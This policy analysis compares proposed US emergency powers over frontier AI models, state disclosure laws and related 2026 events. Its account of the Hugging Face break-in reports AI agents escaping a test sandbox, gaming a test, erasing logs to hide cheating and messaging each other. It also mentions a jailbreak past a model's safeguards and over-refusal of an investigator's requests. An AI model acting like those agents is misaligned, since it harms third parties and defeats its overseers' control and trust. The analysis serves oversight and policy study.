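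The definition would also have weakened Anthropic's main defence in June, which was that other public models could find the same flaws as Fable 5. The bill excludes risks from information that people can get in much the same form "from a source other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model). Help available only from rival chatbots would not qualify. Anthropic could still argue that such help is "publicly available" in the ordinary sense, and a court would have to reconcile the two phrases. The exclusion's wording does prevent one developer's careless release of a dangerous model from freeing everyone else's models from control. Anthropic's own scale for rating jailbreaks lacks this protection.

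The secretary would have to state the facts and main reasons for the finding in writing. If the department had published methods for assessing such risks, it would have to apply them to the model and attach the results. But the emergency section does not require the department to publish any methods, and without them it could skip the technical assessment. The secretary would also have to consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security, whom the secretary appoints, but could overrule that official.

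The department would also get evidence from outside evaluators of the largest developers. A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed outside evaluator. An evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the secretary. The emergency power would cover any developer that has trained a frontier model, whatever its revenue.

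*Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary on the bill, complains that officials would "still only act on large events". It is right that the threshold for suspending a model would be higher than the threshold for reporting one. Developers would have to report a model that escaped their control even if it harmed nobody, but the secretary could not suspend the model on that ground alone. However, the secretary would need only the risk of a large event, not an actual one.

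An order could stop short of a shutdown and restrict only particular people, uses or channels, such as the API, and it could apply only while certain safeguards were missing. For example, the secretary could let a developer keep serving hospitals and power companies it had vetted, but close public access until a new classifier worked. An order could also stop training or the developer's internal use of a model. Export law, by contrast, did not let Lutnick stop Anthropic's American staff from using its models.

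### From a provisional order to a court

Every emergency order would begin as a provisional order, which the secretary could issue on a "preliminary determination" that the risk exists, without the full written finding or a technical assessment. The department would normally have to warn the developer first and give it a chance to respond and fix the problem. The secretary could skip the warning if the danger left no time for it, but would have to explain this in writing and promptly afterwards give the developer a chance to fix the problem.

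The order would bind the developer as soon as the department delivered it, and would expire within 45 days. The secretary could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the department would then have 30 days to hold it and decide. The provisional order would last no more than seven days after that decision, so a developer could end it sooner by asking early.

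At the hearing, the developer would be entitled to all the information the secretary had relied on, and the secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order. The bill does not exempt classified information from this disclosure, which could discourage officials from using intelligence about who is trying to misuse a model. It also does not define "adequate evidence," and it lets the secretary choose the hearing officer.

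If the danger lasted longer, the secretary could issue a final order while the provisional one was still in force. The secretary would first have to make the full written finding and decide any request for a hearing. A final order would last 90 days. The secretary could renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, but each renewal would require a new finding on the current facts. The developer could apply at any time to have an order lifted, and the department would have to answer within 14 days.

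Both kinds of order must state which acts or circumstances create the danger, what the developer may no longer do, and what would end the restriction. If a repair would make the model safe enough, the order must describe it. Congress would get a copy within three days. The department would have to publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, with redactions where necessary, but it would not have to publish a provisional order when it issues one.

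No court could review a provisional order until a final order followed. Only the federal district court in Washington could then hear a challenge, and it could set the final order aside only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Judges applying that standard usually give officials considerable leeway. If the secretary withdrew the provisional order or let it expire, there would be no final order to challenge. An 18-day order like the one in June would therefore be legally exempt from ordinary judicial review, even if a court could hear the case in time.

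The bill does let courts hear claims that the emergency section itself, or the secretary's authority under the Act, is unconstitutional. It is less clear whether this covers a company that accepts the law but accuses the secretary of using it to punish speech. Anthropic proved something close to that in California about one of the Pentagon's designations. Judges are reluctant to read a statute as ruling out every way of bringing a constitutional claim, so they might hear the case anyway. The sponsors presumably wanted to stop a judge from suspending an order in its first week, when the evidence is thinnest, though the official who issued the order also has the least evidence then.

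The penalties are severe enough that few companies would ignore an order. A violation could bring a fine of up to $10 million per day, and a person who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years. The government could also get an injunction without proving that the violation would cause irreparable harm.

### Modified copies and open weights

Unless it provided otherwise, an order would also cover altered versions of the model, including versions retrained, compressed or merged with another model. This would stop a developer from relaunching the same model under a new name after minor changes. The order would also cover new models trained in substantial part on the restricted model's outputs, a practice called distillation, which export law handles poorly.

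The emergency section does not mention open-weight models, but the bill's definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to copy or modify, so the secretary could forbid a developer to publish weights. An order issued after publication would achieve much less, because it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone else who knew of the order and acted together with them. It would not bind a stranger who had already downloaded the weights and was running them at home. A website that kept distributing the files after officials had told it about the order might count as acting together with the developer.

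As written, the bill also covers foreign developers, because it applies to any company "operating in interstate or foreign commerce". An American court could fine a Chinese laboratory that does business in the United States, but it could not force the laboratory to remove weights from a server in China, and it could do nothing about existing copies.

### A single federal route, with a way around it

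The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency section the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An action outside the section would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue to have a court declare it so. This is probably the most valuable part of the bill for companies, because an administration could not use an older law to avoid the deadlines and hearings.

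However, the restriction depends on the government's reason for acting. In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that foreign military intelligence services might use Anthropic's models, and did not mention 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. If the FRONTIER Act had been in force, Commerce could have argued that the clause did not apply because it was preventing diversion, an ordinary purpose of export control. Anthropic could have replied that the real reason was the jailbreak, since the government lifted the controls after the company repaired the safeguards. Anthropic would have been helped by the clause's coverage of actions taken "in substantial part" because of catastrophic risk, but it would still have had to prove officials' motives.

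The government can also get around the clause through informal pressure. White House offices asked OpenAI in June to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners, without issuing anything that a court could declare unenforceable. The clause covers any "action" that has the effect of limiting a model, which could arguably include a request. But a company that is afraid to refuse a request is unlikely to sue over it.

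### The AI Kill Switch Act

In an opinion article, Lieu used the June order to argue for his own bill, writing that Washington had improvised with a trade tool and had "nothing between 'do nothing' and a shutdown felt around the world". His bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would require companies to build in advance and maintain the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The Homeland Security secretary, acting through the head of the cybersecurity agency CISA, would write the detailed rules. These could include milder steps, such as slowing a model, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version.

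This part of the bill addresses a problem that the FRONTIER Act mostly leaves to developers. A company can't carry out an order to cut off one group of users if it can't identify them, as Anthropic found in June. The bill would also require the department to consider whether shutting off a model could disrupt critical infrastructure.

The emergency power in the same bill is narrower than Lieu's argument suggests. Under the bill's text, the secretary may issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred outside red-teaming or other structured testing. One kind of incident is unintended conduct by a model that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The other kinds require no damage, and include a model resisting a shutdown, hiding its abilities or actions from monitoring, or pursuing a goal that neither its developer nor its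 operator intended. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) described the power more broadly, as covering models that the government considers too dangerous.

The bill therefore suits a rogue agent better than a model that is dangerous because of how people could use it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July would probably have met the test once they had left OpenAI's controlled environment. The sponsors announced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that break-in. If researchers showed that anyone could use a model to design a pathogen, but nobody had yet done so, the secretary would have no incident to cite. The definition may also be too broad for some failures. An AI office assistant that deletes the wrong folder has arguably pursued a goal nobody intended, although the requirement that orders be proportionate should prevent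 a national shutdown over it.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days, without waiting for a second, more formal order, so the Kill Switch Act would give developers quicker access to a judge than the FRONTIER Act. But its orders would have no end date, and the secretary would not have to specify what would end them. Disobeying an order could cost a company $20 million per day.

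The two bills also cover different companies. The Kill Switch Act applies to businesses that offer a model through an API, hosted service or similar service and earn at least $500 million a year from it. A laboratory that only publishes weights would probably be exempt, but a large cloud company that runs the laboratory's model for paying customers could be covered. That might let Homeland Security stop American hosting of a Chinese open-weight model. Users would then lose the most convenient way to use the model, but they could still run their own copies.

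Foreign governments were already uneasy about the US government's control over American models. On 22 July, the day before the sponsors introduced the bill, Reuters reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to counter talk of a "kill switch" on US technology. According to Politico, that talk followed the White House's abrupt restrictions on new models.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who wrote the 2023 licensing framework, prefer to have models checked before release. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would bar developers from deploying an advanced system unless they took part in a federal evaluation programme at the Department of Energy. The Act would have guaranteed officials an early look at Fable 5, but they got one without it, and Amazon's researchers still found a way past the model's safeguards. Evaluation before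 release is useful, but somebody also needs the power to act on problems found afterwards.

### Anthropic's leaked draft

Anthropic's proposal would leave that decision to a federal judge, and the Commerce Department would have to petition the court and prove its case. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the government could block a model only because of a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. These thresholds are almost the same as the FRONTIER Act's, but the procedure is very different.

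The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators, according to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. It would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Only the company's lawyers could therefore cite specific statutory language for their side of the balance, though a judge would presumably consider the harm of availability anyway, since it is the reason for the petition.

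Outside evaluators would check the laboratories' models and report an imminent risk to Commerce within 72 hours, as under the FRONTIER Act. The evaluators would have to register, but they would not need a licence or have to meet any standards. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding audit at the lowest price. This matters for the emergency power because Commerce would rely on them for much of its evidence. Hashim also criticised the draft for never allowing the department to set standards for evaluators or for safe models, which would leave only Congress able to tighten the rules. He considered the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, failures to contain a model and AI that automates AI research.

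Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act would both override state laws on disclosure, audits and incident reports. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic's draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds. This is hard to reconcile with the policy Anthropic (2026) published in June in its *Advanced AI Framework*, which was that any override of state law should be narrow and that states should keep full authority unless Congress passed a strong federal law. After the leak, Anthropic conceded that the draft's wording was "not precise enough" and promised to change it.

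### The facts of 12 June under each scheme

The table shows how the proposals would have applied on the evening Lutnick's letter arrived. By then Amazon's researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and nobody had reported an attack that used it.

| | What happened | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce secretary | Commerce secretary, after consulting the Under Secretary | Homeland Security secretary, after consulting Commerce and the intelligence director | Federal judge, at Commerce's request |
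| Threshold | Unacceptable risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence | Present or impending risk of over 50 casualties or over $1 billion in damage | An incident that has already occurred outside testing | Foreseeable and imminent risk of similar size |
| Notice | None required | Warning and a chance to repair, unless there is no time | None required before an order | Court petition |
| Scope | All foreign users; in practice, everyone | Any part of training, release or internal use | Anything proportionate, up to a shutdown | Release or use of the model |
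| Duration | No end date; lifted after 18 days | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 | No end date | Set by the judge |
| Review | One customer's lawsuit, dropped without a ruling | Hearing within 30 days of a request; court only after a final order | Petition to the secretary, then an appeals court | Judge decides before the order |
| Likely result | Both models offline | Provisional order possible | No power to act | Probably no order on Anthropic's account; uncertain on Sacks's |

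Lieu's Kill Switch Act would almost certainly have provided no power in the case he used to argue for it, because the jailbreak came out of testing and the model had done what its users asked.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the result would have depended on whose account of the bypass was right. Anthropic described a few minor, already known flaws, which would not threaten $1 billion in damage. If David Sacks was right that the bypass gave people access to a cyber weapon, the secretary could have made a preliminary determination that evening. Skipping the warning would have been harder to justify, because the company was evidently willing to talk with officials. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) notes that Anthropic had given the government a preview of the model before release and had worked with officials to reduce the risks. Sacks claimed that officials had asked the company to repair or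 withdraw the model, and if they did, that conversation might have counted as the warning.

An order limited to foreigners would have had the same effect as Lutnick's letter, because Anthropic could not sort users by nationality. The secretary could instead have ordered public access closed until the safeguard classifier blocked Amazon's technique. Project Glasswing's partners, whom Anthropic had already vetted, could then have kept access to Mythos 5.

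The Act would have given Anthropic reasons for the order and a statement of what it had to fix, but not necessarily a faster return to the market. Congress would have received a copy of the order by 15 June. If Anthropic had asked for a hearing that day, the department would have had until 15 July to decide, and the provisional order would have expired by 22 July. Without a hearing, the order could have lasted until 27 July. Lutnick actually lifted the controls on 30 June, well before the July dates.

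Under Anthropic's draft, both models would still have been on sale when the weekend began. The government's lawyers would have had to turn Amazon's report into evidence and show a judge that it met the threshold. Anthropic would have responded with its tests of weaker models, and might well have won. Whether that would have been a good result depends on how serious the bypass was.

### Should the judge come first?

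Safety advocates objected that the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Calvin argued that it would probably make a court order harder to get than existing law does. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argued that officials should instead be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards, because some mistakes with frontier AI cannot be undone. He added that things already worked this way, as with Fable 5, but without a proper procedure.

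Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics in a statement that Mowshowitz reprints. He said the power to halt a model is substantial and that the law should guard it against abuse. Anthropic wanted courts to act quickly, as they can when people are about to be hurt at a workplace, and Cimino accepted that the bar must not be so high that nobody uses the power. The comparison with workplace safety is a good one because a judge can issue a temporary restraining order without first hearing the employer. If the law let Commerce get such an order overnight, requiring a court's approval would delay a halt by hours, not weeks.

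After the retaliation ruling in California and Lutnick's letter in June, Anthropic has good reason to worry about abuse. Mowshowitz also takes that danger seriously, but thinks the company put its business interests first. Both can be true, because a company that was subjected to a badly run power can usefully describe what went wrong, but also has more to gain than anyone else from a weak replacement.

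The draft might not have protected Anthropic from another is-informed letter like the one in June. Stanciuc reports that it would bar any other agency or official from suspending a model, but Cimino said that it would not replace the government's export controls or other national-security powers. If Cimino is right, an administration that wanted to avoid a judge could send another such letter. The FRONTIER Act's exclusive route is easier to enforce against that tactic, although it leaves a gap for actions taken for other stated reasons.

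The critics have the stronger case on speed, because a court that owes no deference needs a full argument before it can rule, and an attacker can act in the meantime. But the defenders are more persuasive on review, since under the FRONTIER Act the secretary declares the danger, appoints the main adviser and picks the hearing officer, and no outside body can correct a mistake for 45 days. Congress could address both problems by letting the secretary issue an immediate order that expires after a week or two unless a judge extends it. None of the three proposals does this, although the Kill Switch Act comes close by letting a company go to court immediately.

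### A threshold that many frontier models may not reach

The FRONTIER Act's emergency power applies only to frontier models, whose training must have used more than 10^26 operations, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The count includes the original training run and later work by the developer, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

Figures that Anthropic published on 4 December 2026 make this threshold look badly out of date. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* reports that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. If Fable 5 was below the threshold, the secretary could not have used the emergency section in June, however dangerous the bypass was. The paper adds that public estimates of Anthropic's training computation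 have usually been too high, so outsiders cannot reliably tell which models are covered.

The clause that makes the emergency section the only federal way to restrict a model would also not cover models below the threshold. Commerce could still restrict one of them through an is-informed letter, with no deadline, hearing or statement of what would end the restriction. The bill was meant to replace this improvised treatment, but smaller models would still get it, even if they were more dangerous than the larger models that got the full procedure.

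The bill requires officials to set the threshold so that it covers the models that present catastrophic risk, but they may only raise it. They could not lower it by regulation to cover a dangerous model trained with less computation. The sponsors probably expected training runs to keep growing and wanted to avoid burdening ordinary models. Anthropic's statement suggests that smaller training runs could also come to produce dangerous models, because it attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, which let a developer get more from the same computation.

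The Kill Switch Act covers systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at current cloud prices. Suppose, as a rough estimate, that a chip rents for $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. Then $100 million buys 50 million hours, or about 7 × 10^25 operations, somewhat less than the FRONTIER Act's threshold. If the rental price halves, the same money buys about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, and the Kill Switch Act becomes the more lenient of the two. However, Homeland Security would have to revisit its definition every year and could take a model's capabilities into account.

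Newsom raised this objection in 2024, when he vetoed California's SB 1047 partly because smaller models might prove just as dangerous. Computation still has advantages as a trigger, because a developer can estimate it before training starts and it does not depend on a test that a model might deliberately fail. Companies need to know in advance whether standing duties such as annual audits will apply to them, so an imperfect threshold may be better than none.

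The threshold of 10^26 operations is less necessary for an emergency order, which names one model and already requires the secretary to find that the model threatens more than 50 people or $1 billion in property. Applying the threshold as well adds little protection for the public, but it does protect small developers from officials who might threaten them with an order on weak evidence. Congress could address that concern by requiring better evidence or a faster hearing, and keep the threshold for the paperwork requirements.

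## What developers must disclose, and to whom, 2025 to December 2026

Officials cannot restrict a dangerous model until they learn that it is dangerous, and the developer usually knows first. Since 2025 three states have passed laws that require developers to share information about how they manage risk, what their new models can do, and what has gone wrong with them. Flaws that a model has found in other people's software fall outside these laws, and companies report them under an older, mostly voluntary custom.

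### Three state laws

Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The new law took effect in January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties and all of its fines apply only to large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

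Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess dangerous capabilities, protect unreleased weights, respond to incidents and manage the risks of using their own models internally. The state does not set the standard, but it can fine a company for breaking its own framework, so precise promises carry more legal risk than vague ones. A company can change its promises if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In February a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law over its model GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI disputed this and that the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

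Any developer that releases a new frontier model must also publish a transparency report. Smaller developers need only give basic facts, such as the model's intended uses. Large ones must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outsiders took part. They may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security. Developers need not publish a report for a model they use only internally, but large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks of internal use, normally every three months.

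The law's definition of catastrophic risk uses the same thresholds for casualties and damage as the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress. Both cover a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The bill also covers a model that helps a human hacker, but the law does not, even though that risk was a large part of why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview.

New York's legislature first passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act. It allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and let the attorney general seek an injunction (Willkie, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to change it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amendments she signed in March 2026 brought the act into line with California's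 law. The section on violations in the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has much lower fines and does not mention injunctions.

Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that it was the first state law to require independent safety audits.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
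|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

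California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours from when they have enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so they cannot wait until they are certain. In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. The reports are confidential, and the public will get only anonymous yearly summaries, beginning in California in January 2027.

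An earlier draft of SB 53 required yearly audits, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the final law does not. A late version of the Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, bars auditors with a financial interest in the developer and forbids developers to tie an auditor's pay to the result. It also requires developers to publish a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it. However, the auditor checks whether the company has followed the law and its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass.

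A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to receive one.

### No state power to stop a model

None of the three laws lets a state order a developer to withdraw a model. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, but SB 53 does not. New York and Illinois go slightly further by forbidding large developers to build or run a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. But the statement lists the company's owners, offices and contacts, and contains nothing about the model's safety. Under the late version of the Illinois bill, a company that operates without a current statement can, after a hearing, be penalized $1,000 a day.

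An incident report could still lead indirectly to a shutdown, because California may pass it to the federal government and the Commerce Department could respond with another is-informed letter. SB 53 does not give California similar permission to share the quarterly summaries of internal risk. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, criticise such restrictions because these summaries are among the most likely sources of information that matters for national security.

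The laws may also not cover many of the models they were written for, because they share the FRONTIER Act's computing threshold. Anthropic says most of its 2026 models fall below that threshold, so they need neither a transparency report nor an incident report. California's technology department must recommend updates to the definition every year, starting by January 2027, but the legislature would have to adopt them. Congress might also override the state laws, as the FRONTIER Act would in part.

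### The Hugging Face break-in

The best test of these rules so far came in July 2026, when only California's law was in force. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to have no internet access, but they got online and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. The dates in the table come mainly from OpenAI's later technical report.

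| Date | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents leave messages for one another and reach the internet without permission | A team inside OpenAI |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to a cyber test; they decide it need not stop | OpenAI's on-call responders |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of an internal software service, and take it offline | OpenAI's responders |
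| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which detects and contains the intrusion | Hugging Face, but not who was responsible |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in, having reported it to law enforcement | The public, but not who was responsible |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the break-in to its own agents and tells Hugging Face | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its role | Everyone |

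The victim, Hugging Face, therefore told the public five days before the developer did. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff asked hosted frontier models to analyse records of the attack, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own machines. In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) said it had since admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme.

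California probably did not require OpenAI to report any of this. SB 53 lists four types of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm, such as a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, which counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

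Arnold and Llerena doubted that the break-in met all these conditions. When they wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. OpenAI later disclosed in its technical report that the models sometimes tried to erase or alter their logs to conceal cheating, which strengthens the case for deception. Catastrophic risk is harder to show, because the break-in injured nobody and did limited financial damage. On 10 August Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The state could have argued that it did, because the law names autonomous cyberattacks as one of the dangers and OpenAI's agents had just carried one out.

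New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their laws would probably have led to the same result had they been in force. The original RAISE Act would have been more likely to cover the break-in. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, that version's reportable incidents included a model acting on its own without a user's request and a critical failure of technical controls, if the incident provided demonstrable evidence of increased risk. Legislators replaced that definition less than four months before the break-in.

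OpenAI told the public the day after it learned its agents were responsible, so from that point it would not have mattered whether the law allowed 15 days or 72 hours to report. The deadline could have mattered more if the law had required a report once staff found the compromised service on 5 July. A 72-hour deadline would then have expired on 8 July, three days before the agents broke into Hugging Face, and a 15-day deadline on 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended. Even with a report by 8 July, the state could only have asked OpenAI to stop the tests.

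The required report is also very short, with only the date, a brief description, the reasons the event qualifies and, in California, whether it involved internal use. Arnold and Llerena wanted to know how hard it had been to escape the test environment, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether similar incidents had happened before. OpenAI voluntarily answered many such questions in its technical report, including embarrassing ones about May and June, but a less open company could have said nothing. Arnold and Llerena propose a lower threshold for reporting, powers to investigate, and a simple first notice followed by a fuller report, so that staff don't have to write the full report while an attack continues.

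The state may also learn of dangers from employees. SB 53 protects staff responsible for handling safety incidents if they warn the state about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. This protection might have helped at OpenAI. Executives there had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacking began, according to a New York Times report cited in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

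Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes soon after OpenAI's. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that none of these incidents triggered SB 53, and that OpenAI then asked California to strengthen the law.

### The White House accord

The federal response was a set of promises called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (President Trump's preferred name for AI), which Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control. A company should monitor its models during training and use, partly to ensure that they do not hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team and, independently, an outside auditor should check that this monitoring works. A board committee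 should receive the reports and make sure problems are fixed.

The accord initially set no deadlines. In December the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and aim for the board committee to meet by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

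The accord also sets no penalty for missing a deadline. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Amodei signed it for Anthropic but called it only "a start".

The accord could still improve safety inside the companies, since an auditor might have asked why OpenAI's tests resumed on 7 July, two days after staff found the compromised service. But the auditor would have reported to OpenAI's board. Under the accord as Mascellino describes it, the findings do not go to the government or the public, so officials considering an emergency order could not count on seeing them.

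### Flaws in other people's software

A developer whose model finds a flaw in someone else's product normally follows a custom called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The developer tells the product's maker privately and keeps the details secret while the maker prepares a patch. The two sides agree on a publication date, often about 90 days later, and may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw. Without a deadline, some makers would leave the flaw in place. If many products share a flaw, a neutral coordinator may bring their makers together.

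OpenAI followed this custom in July. On 6 July it told the software's maker about the flaw that had allowed its internal service to be compromised. Two days later its agents were using another unknown flaw in the same software to reach the internet. Reporting a flaw protects other users of the software, but it does not contain a model that can find more flaws.

The custom also depends on makers having time to read the reports, and models can now produce thousands of them. Trump's order of 2 June therefore required the government to set up a clearinghouse, which the White House announced on 14 July as Gold Eagle. The Treasury leads it, with contributions from Homeland Security, CISA and the Pentagon, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Gold Eagle is meant to help federal agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies find and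 fix flaws that advanced models discover.

A clearinghouse could spot when two companies' models have found the same flaw, and warn a power company before the details become public. It could also become a target, because attackers would want to steal its list of unpatched flaws. The government also has mixed motives, because American intelligence agencies use software flaws for spying. It has long had a procedure for deciding whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it secret for that use. Companies that report to Gold Eagle would reasonably want to know whether their reports could enter that procedure.

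### Secret weaknesses in cryptography

Coordinated disclosure works best when one maker can fix the flaw. A weakness in a cryptographic method may affect thousands of products, and replacing the method can take years.

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers by an internal Claude model on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to withstand quantum computers. One described a new attack, and the other three supported the security of some lattice systems. Publication let cryptographers check the results quickly. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found that the attack did not break the American standards but expected it to improve. On 3 December NIST, the US standards agency, said it remained confident in the standards.

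Anthropic and OpenAI privately told the US government about other weaknesses they had found, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public. Britain's cybersecurity agency said that unpublished discoveries about cryptography already in use were separate from Anthropic's papers, The Record reported. That week the discoveries led American officials to urge a faster switch to quantum-resistant methods, though the officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

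In early December the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies did not announce a pause in their joint statement on 5 December, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

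A provider can tighten or remove a model's safeguards, just as Anthropic took Fable 5 offline and later restored it, but nobody can withdraw a discovery in the same way. An attack on a cryptographic method may fit in a short paper, and anyone who understands it can use it without the model that found it. Secrecy works only until someone leaks the attack or finds it independently, perhaps with a rival's model, and officials may never learn that this has happened. Even the news that a weakness exists gives other researchers a reason to look for it.

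The repairs also differ, because Anthropic could add a classifier to Fable 5 on its own, while banks, phone makers and governments each have to replace a weak cryptographic method in their own systems. They will do that faster if they know what is wrong, so secrecy slows the repair as well as the attack. Delay can do harm even if nobody can use the attack yet, because a spy can store encrypted messages now and read them once the attack works.

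The NSA also has a conflict of interest, since it both protects American communications and breaks foreign ones, and an unpublished weakness may be useful to it. Its concern may still be justified, but a bank waiting for advice cannot tell which of the agency's two jobs explains the secrecy. The law is little help, because the government's secrecy orders for inventions apply only to patent applications.

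In December the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, on the grounds that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. This is a strong objection to a long pause, since a foreign laboratory could find the same weakness while American researchers waited. It is a weaker objection to briefly withholding the details while the most important systems change over, as careful disclosure often involves. A pause in research would also delay defensive work. Three of Anthropic's four papers supported the security of lattice systems, and organisations need such results when choosing a replacement for older encryption.

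## Powers over dangerous models in the EU, Britain and China, 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to take a general-purpose AI model off the market across the European Union. California, New York and Illinois can make a developer report a danger but cannot make it withdraw the model. Britain has a well-regarded testing institute, but the institute depends on developers for access to their models. China published draft export controls in October that would leave foreigners free to use Chinese models online, almost the opposite of what the US Commerce Department did in June.

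### From a request for documents to a recall

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the European Commission describes as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models or others with an equivalent impact. The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws and the FRONTIER Act. The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk because of its capabilities, as CMS notes. The European rules therefore probably cover many of the Claude models that fell below the American threshold in 2026.

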